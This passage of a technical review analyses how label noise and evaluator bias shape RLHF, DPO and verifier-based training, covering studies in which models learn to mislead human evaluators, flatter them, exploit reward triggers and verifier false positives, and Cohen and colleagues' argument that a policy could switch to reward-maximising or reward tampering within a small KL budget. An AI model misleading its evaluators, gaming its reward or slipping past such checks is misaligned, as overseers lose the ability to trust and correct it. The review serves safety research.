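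An earlier study with real evaluators appeared to show the same effect under ordinary conditions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' short programs and answers to questions about long stories, before and after RLHF. The evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the number of correct answers hardly rose. On answers that were wrong both before and after training, the rate of wrongful approval rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

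Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The policy saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

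Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the dispute is about how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. In the original story task, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward almost nothing except more persuasive arguments. The simulated shop has a similar gap, because its customers cannot check the claims they reward. Once the policy and the reward model could both read the story, accurate answers became an easier way to earn reward.

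## When both kinds of error are present, does the noise protect against the bias or hide it?

An evaluator can be careless and fond of flattery at the same time. Suppose such an evaluator compares two answers, and the margin they perceive has two parts:

perceived margin = difference in quality + bonus for flattery

If the flattering answer is worse by 1 and flattery earns a bonus of 1.5, the evaluator prefers the flattering answer by 0.5. Each recorded choice reflects quality and flattery combined, so random flips shrink their sum without changing its sign. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the learned margin in favor of the flattering answer falls from 0.5 to 0.30.

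Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time and β = 0.5. By the closed-form solution, training on unflipped labels raises the share of the worse answer to 73%, and training on flipped labels raises it to 64%. An error-free evaluator would have lowered it to 12%. The noise reduces the shift toward the worse answer by more than a third but does not reverse it.

Flips also weaken the evaluator's sound judgements. The table compares the flattering pair with a pair in which neither answer flatters and one is worse by 1.

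| Flip rate | Share of the worse answer, flattering pair | Share of the worse answer, ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 41% |

Noise moves both columns towards 50%, which means fewer worse answers on the flattering pair and more on the ordinary one. In a mixture of the two, a flip rate of 0.2 reduces the total number of worse answers only when flattering pairs make up more than 59% of the prompts. If a flattering falsehood does three times as much harm as an ordinary bad answer, the threshold drops to 32%. Few developers would knowingly use an evaluator that falls for flattery so often. Noise might still help on a narrow set of high-stakes questions where evaluators usually choose wrongly.

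Pass-or-fail training gives a similar result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every right response and some wrong ones. It treats training as a smooth climb in average reward, without a KL penalty. Two factors determine whether wrong responses become a larger share of those that pass. First, wrong responses that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their current share, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, updates that favour right responses over rejected ones can favour the accepted wrong responses even more than the right ones, or hold them back, depending on what the responses have in common.

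Now suppose noise reverses each of this verifier's verdicts with probability ε. The average reward becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) times its old value, so every update keeps its direction but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. In this model, the policy follows the same path but takes 1.7 times as long at ε = 0.2. If wrong answers that the verifier accepts would have crowded out right answers without the noise, they still will.

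### How random flips can strengthen a bias

Preference flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a margin of 6 falls to 1.38 and a margin of 0.5 falls to 0.30, so the larger margin goes from 12 times the smaller to less than five times. The shrinkage would be fairly harmless if it reduced every margin by the same proportion.

This matters if evaluators have a few strong, sound preferences and many weak, biased ones. A developer who sees the policy respond too weakly to the strong preferences may lower β to compensate. Restoring the original effect of the margin of 6 would take a β of about 0.115. The policy would then give the flattering answer from the first example 93% of the time, compared with 73% without any flips.

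Random flips can even reverse which answer a reward model prefers. Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 6, but the wrong one is longer, more confident and more flattering, and evaluators give each of those features a bonus of 1. Suppose also that the reward model learned the value of correctness and of each feature from separate pairs of answers, and adds these values up.

| | Unflipped labels | ε = 0.2 |
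|---|---|---|
| Learned value of correctness | 6 | 1.38 |
| Learned value of the three features together | 3 | 1.71 |
| Share of the wrong answer at β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

These are calculated results for an unfavourable case. If the dataset also contained many pairs in which a correct answer without any of the three features was compared with an incorrect answer that had all of them, the labels for those pairs would still favour the correct answer and would push the reward model back toward rewarding correctness.

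Flips can also create a bias where the evaluators had none. Checking a fact takes time and knowledge, while anyone can see whether an answer is clearly laid out, so evaluators probably make more mistakes about correctness than about style. Suppose correctness deserves a margin of 2 and style a margin of 1, and evaluators agree with both weights. If they flip 40% of the labels when judging correctness and 5% when judging style, the reward model learns a margin of 0.31 for correctness and 0.89 for style, so style makes up about three quarters of the combined margin.

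At β = 0.5, the policy should choose a plain correct answer over a stylish wrong one 88% of the time, but with these flip rates it does so only 24% of the time. Unequal flip rates alone are enough to make the policy favor style, even though the flips are random and no evaluator here prefers style to correctness. More labels of the same kind would only make the policy learn that preference more precisely.

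### Why the usual checks miss it

Developers normally hold back some of the labelled pairs to test the reward model. The same evaluators labelled those pairs, so the test labels contain the same bias.

Suppose evaluators label 100 test pairs. On 20 of them they prefer the worse answer because it flatters them, and on the other 80 they prefer the better one. They also flip 10% of their labels at random. A reward model that has learned their preferences perfectly, flattery included, will have a measured accuracy of 90% on average against these labels, but it will pick the better answer only 80% of the time.

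A careful developer might investigate the missing 10 points by asking evaluators to label some pairs twice. The two labels would match 82% of the time, as expected from a flip rate of 10%. The developer would conclude that the reward model makes no mistakes and that careless labels explain the whole shortfall. Correcting the score for noise would then raise it from 90% to 100%, which is further from the truth.

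A reward model that ignored flattery and always picked the better answer would score lower on this test, at 74%, because it would agree with 90% of the labels on the 80 sound pairs and 10% on the other 20. A developer who used this test to choose between the two reward models would pick the biased one.

The bias alone produces that wrong ranking. The noise makes the bias easier to overlook because it could explain the missing points, and it makes the bias harder to find when someone does look. Suppose flattery decides only 2% of the pairs and the flip rate is still 10%. An expert who checks the labels will dispute about 12% of them, and only 16% of the disputed labels will involve flattery. Without the flips, every disputed label would involve flattery, and the pattern would be obvious after a handful of cases.

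Training logs don't reliably reveal accepted errors either. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier. In one, every response the verifier accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. Because the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution. Any alarm based on these records must therefore sound equally often in both cases. Even if a developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong, no method that uses only these records is guaranteed to identify them.

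The same reasoning limits what a KL penalty can do. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the verifier's records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also putting correct responses at risk. Regularisation such as a KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so the result applies to it.

The proofs cover every way of dividing the accepted responses into right and wrong that fits the verifier's verdicts, including many that no sensible person would believe. Someone who reads the responses brings outside knowledge and may spot flattery at once, but this is a new source of judgement that more data from the verifier cannot replace.

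### What correcting for noise does to the bias

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can try to correct for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so.

The backward correction changes the reward so that it equals the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / J

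With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7. A pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. Correct responses pass 90% of the time and earn an average reward of 1, while wrong responses pass 20% of the time and average 0. The drawback is that dividing by a small J magnifies chance errors along with the signal, which increases variance.

The forward correction changes how strongly each response affects the update, and needs only the false negative rate, f. Giving each pass a weight of f and each fail a weight of f − 1 makes the average weight of a right response zero. With the rates above, a wrong response gets an average weight of −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely and right ones more likely. The false positive rate affects only how strongly it does this, so the developer does not need to know that rate. Cai and colleagues found this version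 more stable under heavy noise. They also estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, checking about 10% of the rejections is enough.

When error rates are the same everywhere, neither correction changes the average direction of training, because the random errors had not changed it. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The backward correction shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group, which leaves their advantages unchanged, so GRPO would cancel it completely. El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore either omit the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

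Correcting for verifier errors can still bring worthwhile gains. Gupta and Joshi report that when a verifier rejected right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. Cai and colleagues' method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics problems using a reward model with 2% false positives and 39% false negatives, and their correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

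Some of these gains may simply come from stronger training. Without the division by the standard deviation, the correction divides the reward by J but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which is the same as multiplying β by J. In the school mathematics example J is 0.59, so the correction has the same average effect as cutting β by about 40% and removes the restraint that the noise had provided.

Correcting for the noise also removes the limit it put on the bias. Robust DPO, the preference-training counterpart of the backward correction, recovers what evaluators would have chosen without the flips. In the flattery example, it raises the learned margin from 0.30 back to 0.5 and the share of the worse answer from 64% back to 73%. On the ordinary pair, it lowers the share of the worse answer from 24% back to 12%. The correction works as intended in both cases, and the bias toward flattery returns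 in full because the evaluators actually preferred the flattering answer.

Choosing the correction by its test results won't prevent this. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs but say they tune it in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the same biased evaluators labelled that data, the chosen value will be the one that best reproduces their preferences.

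#### When the error rate varies

Corrections that use one average error rate fail differently when the errors depend on the question. Suppose half the entries in an answer key are wrong, and the wrong entries are mistakes the model often makes. On those questions the verifier rejects every right response and accepts, say, 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4. On the other questions J is 1. If the model does equally well on both sets, the average J is 0.3.

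The backward correction divides by 0.3 on every question. It turns the helpful push of 1 into 3.3 and the harmful push of −0.4 into −1.3, so the model still learns its own mistakes on half of the questions. The forward correction, given the average false negative rate of one half, weights every pass 0.5 and every fail −0.5. These weights are the original verdict minus a constant, so they reward the same mistakes.

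Experiments support this. In Zhu and Kang's study of answer keys filled with a model's own mistakes, the forward correction gained nothing from knowing the true error rate. It also brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO on the human errors in their database-query dataset. Models trained with it were between 5.1% and 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected examples. With one large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the correction produced significantly worse results than leaving the noise uncorrected.

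Correcting with a single flip rate also makes the policy worse in the example of style and correctness. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average flip rate is 0.225. Robust DPO with that rate raises the learned margin for correctness from 0.31 to 0.57, still well short of the true value of 2. It also raises the margin for style from 0.89 to 1.97, about twice its true value. The policy then picks the correct answer over the stylish one only 6% of the time, down from 24% with no correction.

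Xu and colleagues address this by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair. They prove that, if these rates are accurate, training with their loss on flipped labels has the same solution as ordinary training on unflipped ones. Their proof that the method can find accurate flip rates assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences. In practice, they start estimating the flip rates with a partly trained model, relying on neural networks to learn general patterns before memorising exceptions.

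That is a sensible way to find random flips, but a bias is also a general pattern, and a model may well learn it early. The method multiplies the ordinary DPO weight of each label by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Suppose the model has learned to expect flattery to win, and a careful evaluator records a win for the honest answer. If p is 0.05 and ε is 0.2, the label keeps only 13% of its usual weight. The method treats the honest label much as it would treat a slip, because both contradict what the model has learned.

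Robot-style reinforcement learning from preferences shows a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which errors that depended on features of the behaviour significantly worsened the performance of one of the best noise-resistant methods in some settings, and a method with no noise correction often did better. They also note that nobody has tested the forward or backward correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

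### The case for leaving the noise in

The best argument for noise as a safety buffer is that developers rarely know their evaluators' biases in advance. If noise makes a policy learn flattery more slowly and less strongly, users or auditors may notice the flattery before it does much damage. Removing the noise without first finding the bias would also speed up the damage.

Audits strengthen this argument. Moya and colleagues build a correction from true verdicts on a sample of accepted responses. If the correction outweighs the ordinary reward's pressure towards errors, it can reduce accepted errors and make right responses more common. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while the ordinary reward rose, and adding the correction reversed the fall. Random flips at ε = 0.2 would weaken the ordinary reward's pressure by 40%, so a smaller correction from the same audits should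 be enough.

This depends on the audits being more accurate than the training labels. Suppose the auditors have no bias but flip their verdicts as often as the evaluators do. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the policy moves 1.7 times more slowly, but the auditors need 2.8 times as many verdicts to detect the same bias, because the number required grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². If verdicts arrive at a constant rate, the policy will have moved 1.7 times farther by the time the auditors detect the bias than it would have without flips. At ε = 0.4, it will have moved five times farther.

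One experiment suggests that randomness can stop a policy from exploiting an error. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding a trigger word could ruin a model, but Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. They attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. Unreliability could help because a wrong response with the trigger gets an average reward of 0.5, while a right one always gets 1, so the policy gains more by learning to answer correctly.

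Uniform flips don't have this effect. If a trigger always works and something then reverses 20% of all verdicts, a wrong response with the trigger earns 0.8 on average, the same as a right response. The reward still doesn't favor being right. Noise discourages exploitation only if it removes undeserved rewards more often than deserved ones, and a developer who could arrange that would already know a lot about the bias.

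Noise may also hold a model back for longer than the theory of random errors predicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on two small Qwen2.5 models trained on school mathematics with artificial false positives and false negatives. Generating many more responses per prompt did not close the resulting gap in accuracy. But the experiments measured lost accuracy, and they don't show that noise would hold back a bias to the same extent.

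Other results count against the buffer because noisy training made models worse instead of leaving them unchanged. Zhu and Kang replaced every answer in a mathematics dataset with a random whole number. Training then rewards almost no responses, right or wrong, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts little change on average. But the trained model's accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than the untrained model's, depending on the test. Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected noise in the experiments by Cai and colleagues also damaged skills outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

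Developers can also get most of the restraint without the noise. In the flattery example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.84 with clean labels gives the worse answer the same 64% share as flipping labels at ε = 0.2. Strong preferences then keep their proper size relative to weak ones, and an expert who disputes a label is more likely to have found a real bias. But *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that when DPO learns unbounded margins from single labels, a higher β only slows the policy down.

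Their alternative restrains the policy where the developer is unsure. It trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of several reward models that are all consistent with the preference data. Random flips, by contrast, restrain the policy equally whether or not the reward models agree. The alternative performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. It relies on at least one of the reward models being a reasonable guide to true quality, which may not hold if every evaluator shares the bias.

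## Is a model that stays close to its starting point safer?

Training that barely changes a model preserves its faults along with its good behavior. Whether this makes the model safer depends on how safe the starting model was and on whether the feedback would have made it more or less safe.

Consider two reference models. The first gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and its evaluators mistakenly prefer those answers by a margin of 1. The second gives harmful answers to 67% of them, and its evaluators rightly prefer safe answers by a margin of 2. With β = 0.5, the closed-form solution gives these shares of harmful answers after training:

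| Flip rate | Sound start, misleading feedback | Flawed start, informative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 52% |
| No training | 5% | 67% |

Noise spares the first model most of the damage and denies the second most of the repair.

A reference model can also be safe only on familiar prompts. Developers who check such a model on ordinary requests will find that it behaves well and that the trained policy stays close to it. They will learn little from this about unusual requests, where the reference model itself may be unsafe.

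### How harmful are the models that training starts from?

The second case is realistic for models without safety training. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) compares several training methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for safety. An automated judge measured how often each model's answers were harmful. The labels used in this comparison had no added errors.

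| Model | Before safety training | Imitating preferred answers | Conservative DPO | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 67% | 69% | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68% | 70% | 38% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 71% | 32% | 21% | 5% |

Conservative DPO shrinks the learned margins further than DPO does, and it left all three models more harmful than DPO did. Robust DPO, which pushes harder on every label, left them least harmful. The table doesn't show which model was most useful, because the judge counts only harmful answers and a model that refused everything would also score well. A second judge gave much lower harm rates for the untrained Llama models, but its ratings also showed that DPO reduced harm.

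Imitating the preferred answers made Qwen much worse, probably because annotators had marked the safer of two answers, which could still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF and found 82% of them unsafe. DPO can learn from a pair of harmful answers because it needs only their order, but a model that imitates the preferred one learns to give harmful answers.

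Developers usually train a model by imitation first, then use the result as the reference model for preference training. If the imitated answers were bad, a policy that stays close to the reference model also stays close to those answers.

### Caution has to be learned

Noise weakens the training updates that teach models many of their cautious habits. As Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers usually teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The paper argues that models learn to react to cues in the wording, including harmless ones, and therefore refuse some innocent requests too. A model that relies on such cues may also miss a dangerous request phrased in an unfamiliar way.

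Preference training can teach a model to admit uncertainty, and randomly flipped labels weaken that lesson as they would any other. Pass-or-fail training can behave differently. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives a positive reward for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is λ, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

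If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts on answers but still recognises every abstention, the threshold rises from 75% to 92%, so the best policy abstains more often. Here, random errors make the model more cautious in the everyday sense. But the effect depends on the size of the penalty, λ. With λ = 1, the threshold stays at 50%, and with λ = 1/3 it falls from 25% to 8%, so the model guesses more often.

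The threshold also depends on which kind of error the checker makes. At λ = 3, rejecting 20% of right answers raises it to 94%, while accepting 20% of wrong answers lowers it to 69%. An AI verifier that mostly errs by accepting wrong answers could therefore teach a model to guess more.

Developers can adjust this trade-off directly by choosing how much to reward a model for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Developers would not have this control over the model's caution if they relied on a checker's accidental errors.

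### Does noisier training produce more harmful answers?

Few experiments measure harmful behaviour while varying the rate of random label errors. In one of the clearest, reported in *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. A safety classifier judged the trained model's answers to 100 prompts, and GPT-4 compared them with the starting model's answers.

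| Flip rate | Answers judged safe | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 59.3% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 56.8% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 53.4% |

Models trained on noisier labels were less safe. Their lead over an even score fell from 9.3 to 6.8 to 3.4 points as noise increased, roughly in proportion to 1 − 2ε. Shrinkage towards a less safe starting model would produce this pattern. With only 100 prompts, however, chance could explain much of the seven-point fall in safety, and the match with 1 − 2ε may be partly luck.

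Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to suspicious words within each answer, recovered some of the lost safety, keeping 53% of answers safe at a flip rate of 40%. *Selective Geometry Control* also reports that, in tests with two small models, DPO's win rate on safety fell markedly as the flip rate rose to 40%.

Correcting errors in the reward model's training labels has a similar benefit. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted labels in PKU-SafeRLHF at rates that varied from answer to answer, and used a small set of clean labels to estimate those rates. They then trained policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the correction raised Qwen3-8B's safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.522 to 0.696. The experiment compares corrected with uncorrected labels at a fixed level of noise, so it doesn't show how safety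 changes as noise increases.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a counterexample to the assumption that better labellers always make a flawed model safer. The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to exploit its reward. Further training on labels generated for consistency reduced this behaviour by 19.5%. When labels from a weaker model replaced half of them, the reduction grew to 39.0%. Labels from a stronger model shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The weaker model's labels were not random flips, and the cause of these differences is unclear.

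We can't tell whether a model is safer from its refusal rate alone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a small Llama model became less harmful over five rounds of fine-tuning while complying with more requests. A model can comply with a dangerous-sounding request and still give a safe answer.

Real errors in safety data also differ from artificial label flips. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the system's disagreements with PKU-SafeRLHF labels mostly concerned borderline answers and reflected different safety rules. Such errors would push a policy towards one set of rules, whereas random flips would keep it near its starting point.

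### When the starting model has learned the wrong answers

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) provides the best test of a flawed starting point. It tests what happens when evaluators struggle both to write the example answers that a model first imitates and to compare the model's later responses.

To imitate such evaluators, they used small language models to supervise larger ones. A small model learned a task from correct examples and then wrote demonstrations, many of them wrong, for new problems. A classifier built from the same small model chose one answer from each pair. The tasks were school mathematics, SQL database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The supervising models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models they supervised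 had 7 or 70 billion.

The larger models became more accurate than the supervisors they imitated, but they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes and fell well short of models trained on correct demonstrations. Several rounds of preference training with DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the models worse.

The KL penalty explains much of the failure. In the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 10. With perfect comparisons, a smaller β gave better results, and policies that moved further from the reference model gained more. With unreliable comparisons, a small β led to overoptimisation, and only a suitably large one gave any gain. But a β that large also kept the policy from changing enough to correct what it had learned from bad demonstrations.

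Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
4. Ask the unreliable evaluator to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
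5. Replace a demonstration when the evaluator prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices the evaluator is most confident about.

A fresh copy of the original pretrained model then learns from the updated demonstrations. The data improves as long as evaluators are right more often than they are wrong. Evaluators are still necessary, because replacing demonstrations without any comparisons lowered performance on every task.

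Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the accuracies were:

| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

In this case, the refined model improved by moving away from the first imitation-trained model, and even after one round it had moved much further from it than the DPO models had.

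The method has its own restraints. It changes a limited share of the data each round, and the model imitates complete answers instead of optimizing a score. Restarting from the pretrained model also keeps errors from accumulating directly in the weights from one round to the next. Developers can therefore limit the damage from bad feedback without keeping the model close to a flawed reference model.

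The DPO variants also ranked differently here than when researchers flipped labels at random. Robust DPO went from first to last, and conservative DPO came first, though the gaps here are small. Ye and colleagues describe their supervisors' errors as systematic. When errors are systematic, undoing the shrinkage also restores the bias.

The comparison was repeated with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to compare two answers. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, which is a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest. Another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement steadily improved a 70-billion-parameter model. DPO improved it slowly with a large β, and quickly but only briefly with a small one.

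The human comparisons were fairly reliable, so they are a weaker test of bad feedback than the simulations. The experiments also don't cover RLHF with a separate reward model. In the safety task, about half of the test prompts were unsafe requests, but the reported win rate combines refusal with general helpfulness, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

### What a small KL divergence allows

By Pinsker's inequality, no category of response can differ in frequency between a model and its reference model by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.02, a kind of answer that the reference model gives 30% of the time must stay between 20% and 40%. This rules out sweeping changes in behaviour, but a rare and disastrous response could still become much more common.

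Staying close to the starting model may offer little protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can reach any average reward while its divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

To see why, suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises their frequency to one in 100 increases the average score by at least 10 points, at a divergence of about 0.15. Errors above a million points are far rarer, but producing them once in 100,000 answers gives the same 10-point gain at a divergence of just 0.0003. Nearly all of that policy's answers are as good as before and the rest are overrated, so the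 higher score reflects no real improvement. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. An answer that appears once in a billion billion attempts will almost certainly never come up, so training can't reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to make both reward and divergence grow. They worry more about training that caps the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy at the cap can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme.

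Their own tests are also fairly reassuring. They scored random text and ordinary model outputs with two public reward models, and the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. A more powerful search might find sequences that raise it further, and later reward models may behave differently.

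Bounded rewards avoid the problem. For example, a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot produce an extreme score. Random label flips may also help a little, because they limit the margin that a reward model learns when it pools many comparisons.

Light tails alone do not guarantee that optimisation improves quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising a light-tailed reward leads to ever higher quality, but their proof assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. In one of their counterexamples, middling answers receive noisy scores, while very good and very bad answers are scored exactly. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling answers, so selecting only the very highest-scoring answers yields no gain in quality, even though the errors average zero.

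*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reaches a more optimistic conclusion without assuming that quality and errors are independent. In its formal setting, when both are light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has. The paper also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which overoptimisation still occurs. Whether a KL penalty is enough therefore depends on how the largest errors arise, which a developer can't determine from the KL divergence.

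### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

Cohen and colleagues point out that the reference model only imitates the people whose text it learned from, and in situations that text doesn't cover, its output is a guess at what they would do. This weakness remains even if everyone trusts those people.

A trusted person might never take some dangerous action, while the imitator, having no evidence about it, gives it a 1% chance. The imitator still scores very well on the usual measure of prediction error, with a divergence of only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has no KL penalty, but it takes the action about once in a hundred attempts, and its divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

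Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then start maximising the reward. Because the event has never happened, nothing in the training data contradicts this. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the ordinary one. A policy can then make the switch with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

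More training data helps very little, because new kinds of events keep occurring and some of them will be simple to describe. The theorem matters for safety if the policies with the highest rewards are dangerous, for instance because they involve tampering with the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents but do not prove it.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy based on another copy to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the policy's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation.

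The trained policy, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and so avoided the risk of a negative one. Once both sides were silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so the policy used most of its KL allowance to start the pattern and very little to continue it. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained policy's 85% of the time with the smaller allowance and 89% with the larger one. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

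Random noise is also a limited deterrent when the divergence penalty applies only once. Suppose an exploit adds 10 units of divergence at the start and then earns an extra 0.1 reward per reply, with β = 0.1. With clean rewards, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 10 replies. If random errors multiply the gain by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, this takes 17 replies at a flip rate of 0.2 and 50 at 0.4. Noise can deter the exploit in short conversations, but an agent working on a long task may still gain from the exploit.

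Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealised imitator is unrealistic. They also acknowledge that the experiment shows a policy steering towards simple behaviour but does not confirm that the best-rewarded behaviour is always simple. They do not recommend replacing KL divergence with another common distance measure. Limiting total variation distance, for example, would let a policy take actions that the reference model would never take.

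They propose changing the reference model. A pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 3%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of these models is correct, a policy that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted person.

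This connects closeness with caution in the everyday sense, because the policy asks for help where the plausible models disagree. In theory, it needs to ask less often as it learns. But the imitator is too demanding to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no reliable approximation for a modern language model, so they could not test it.
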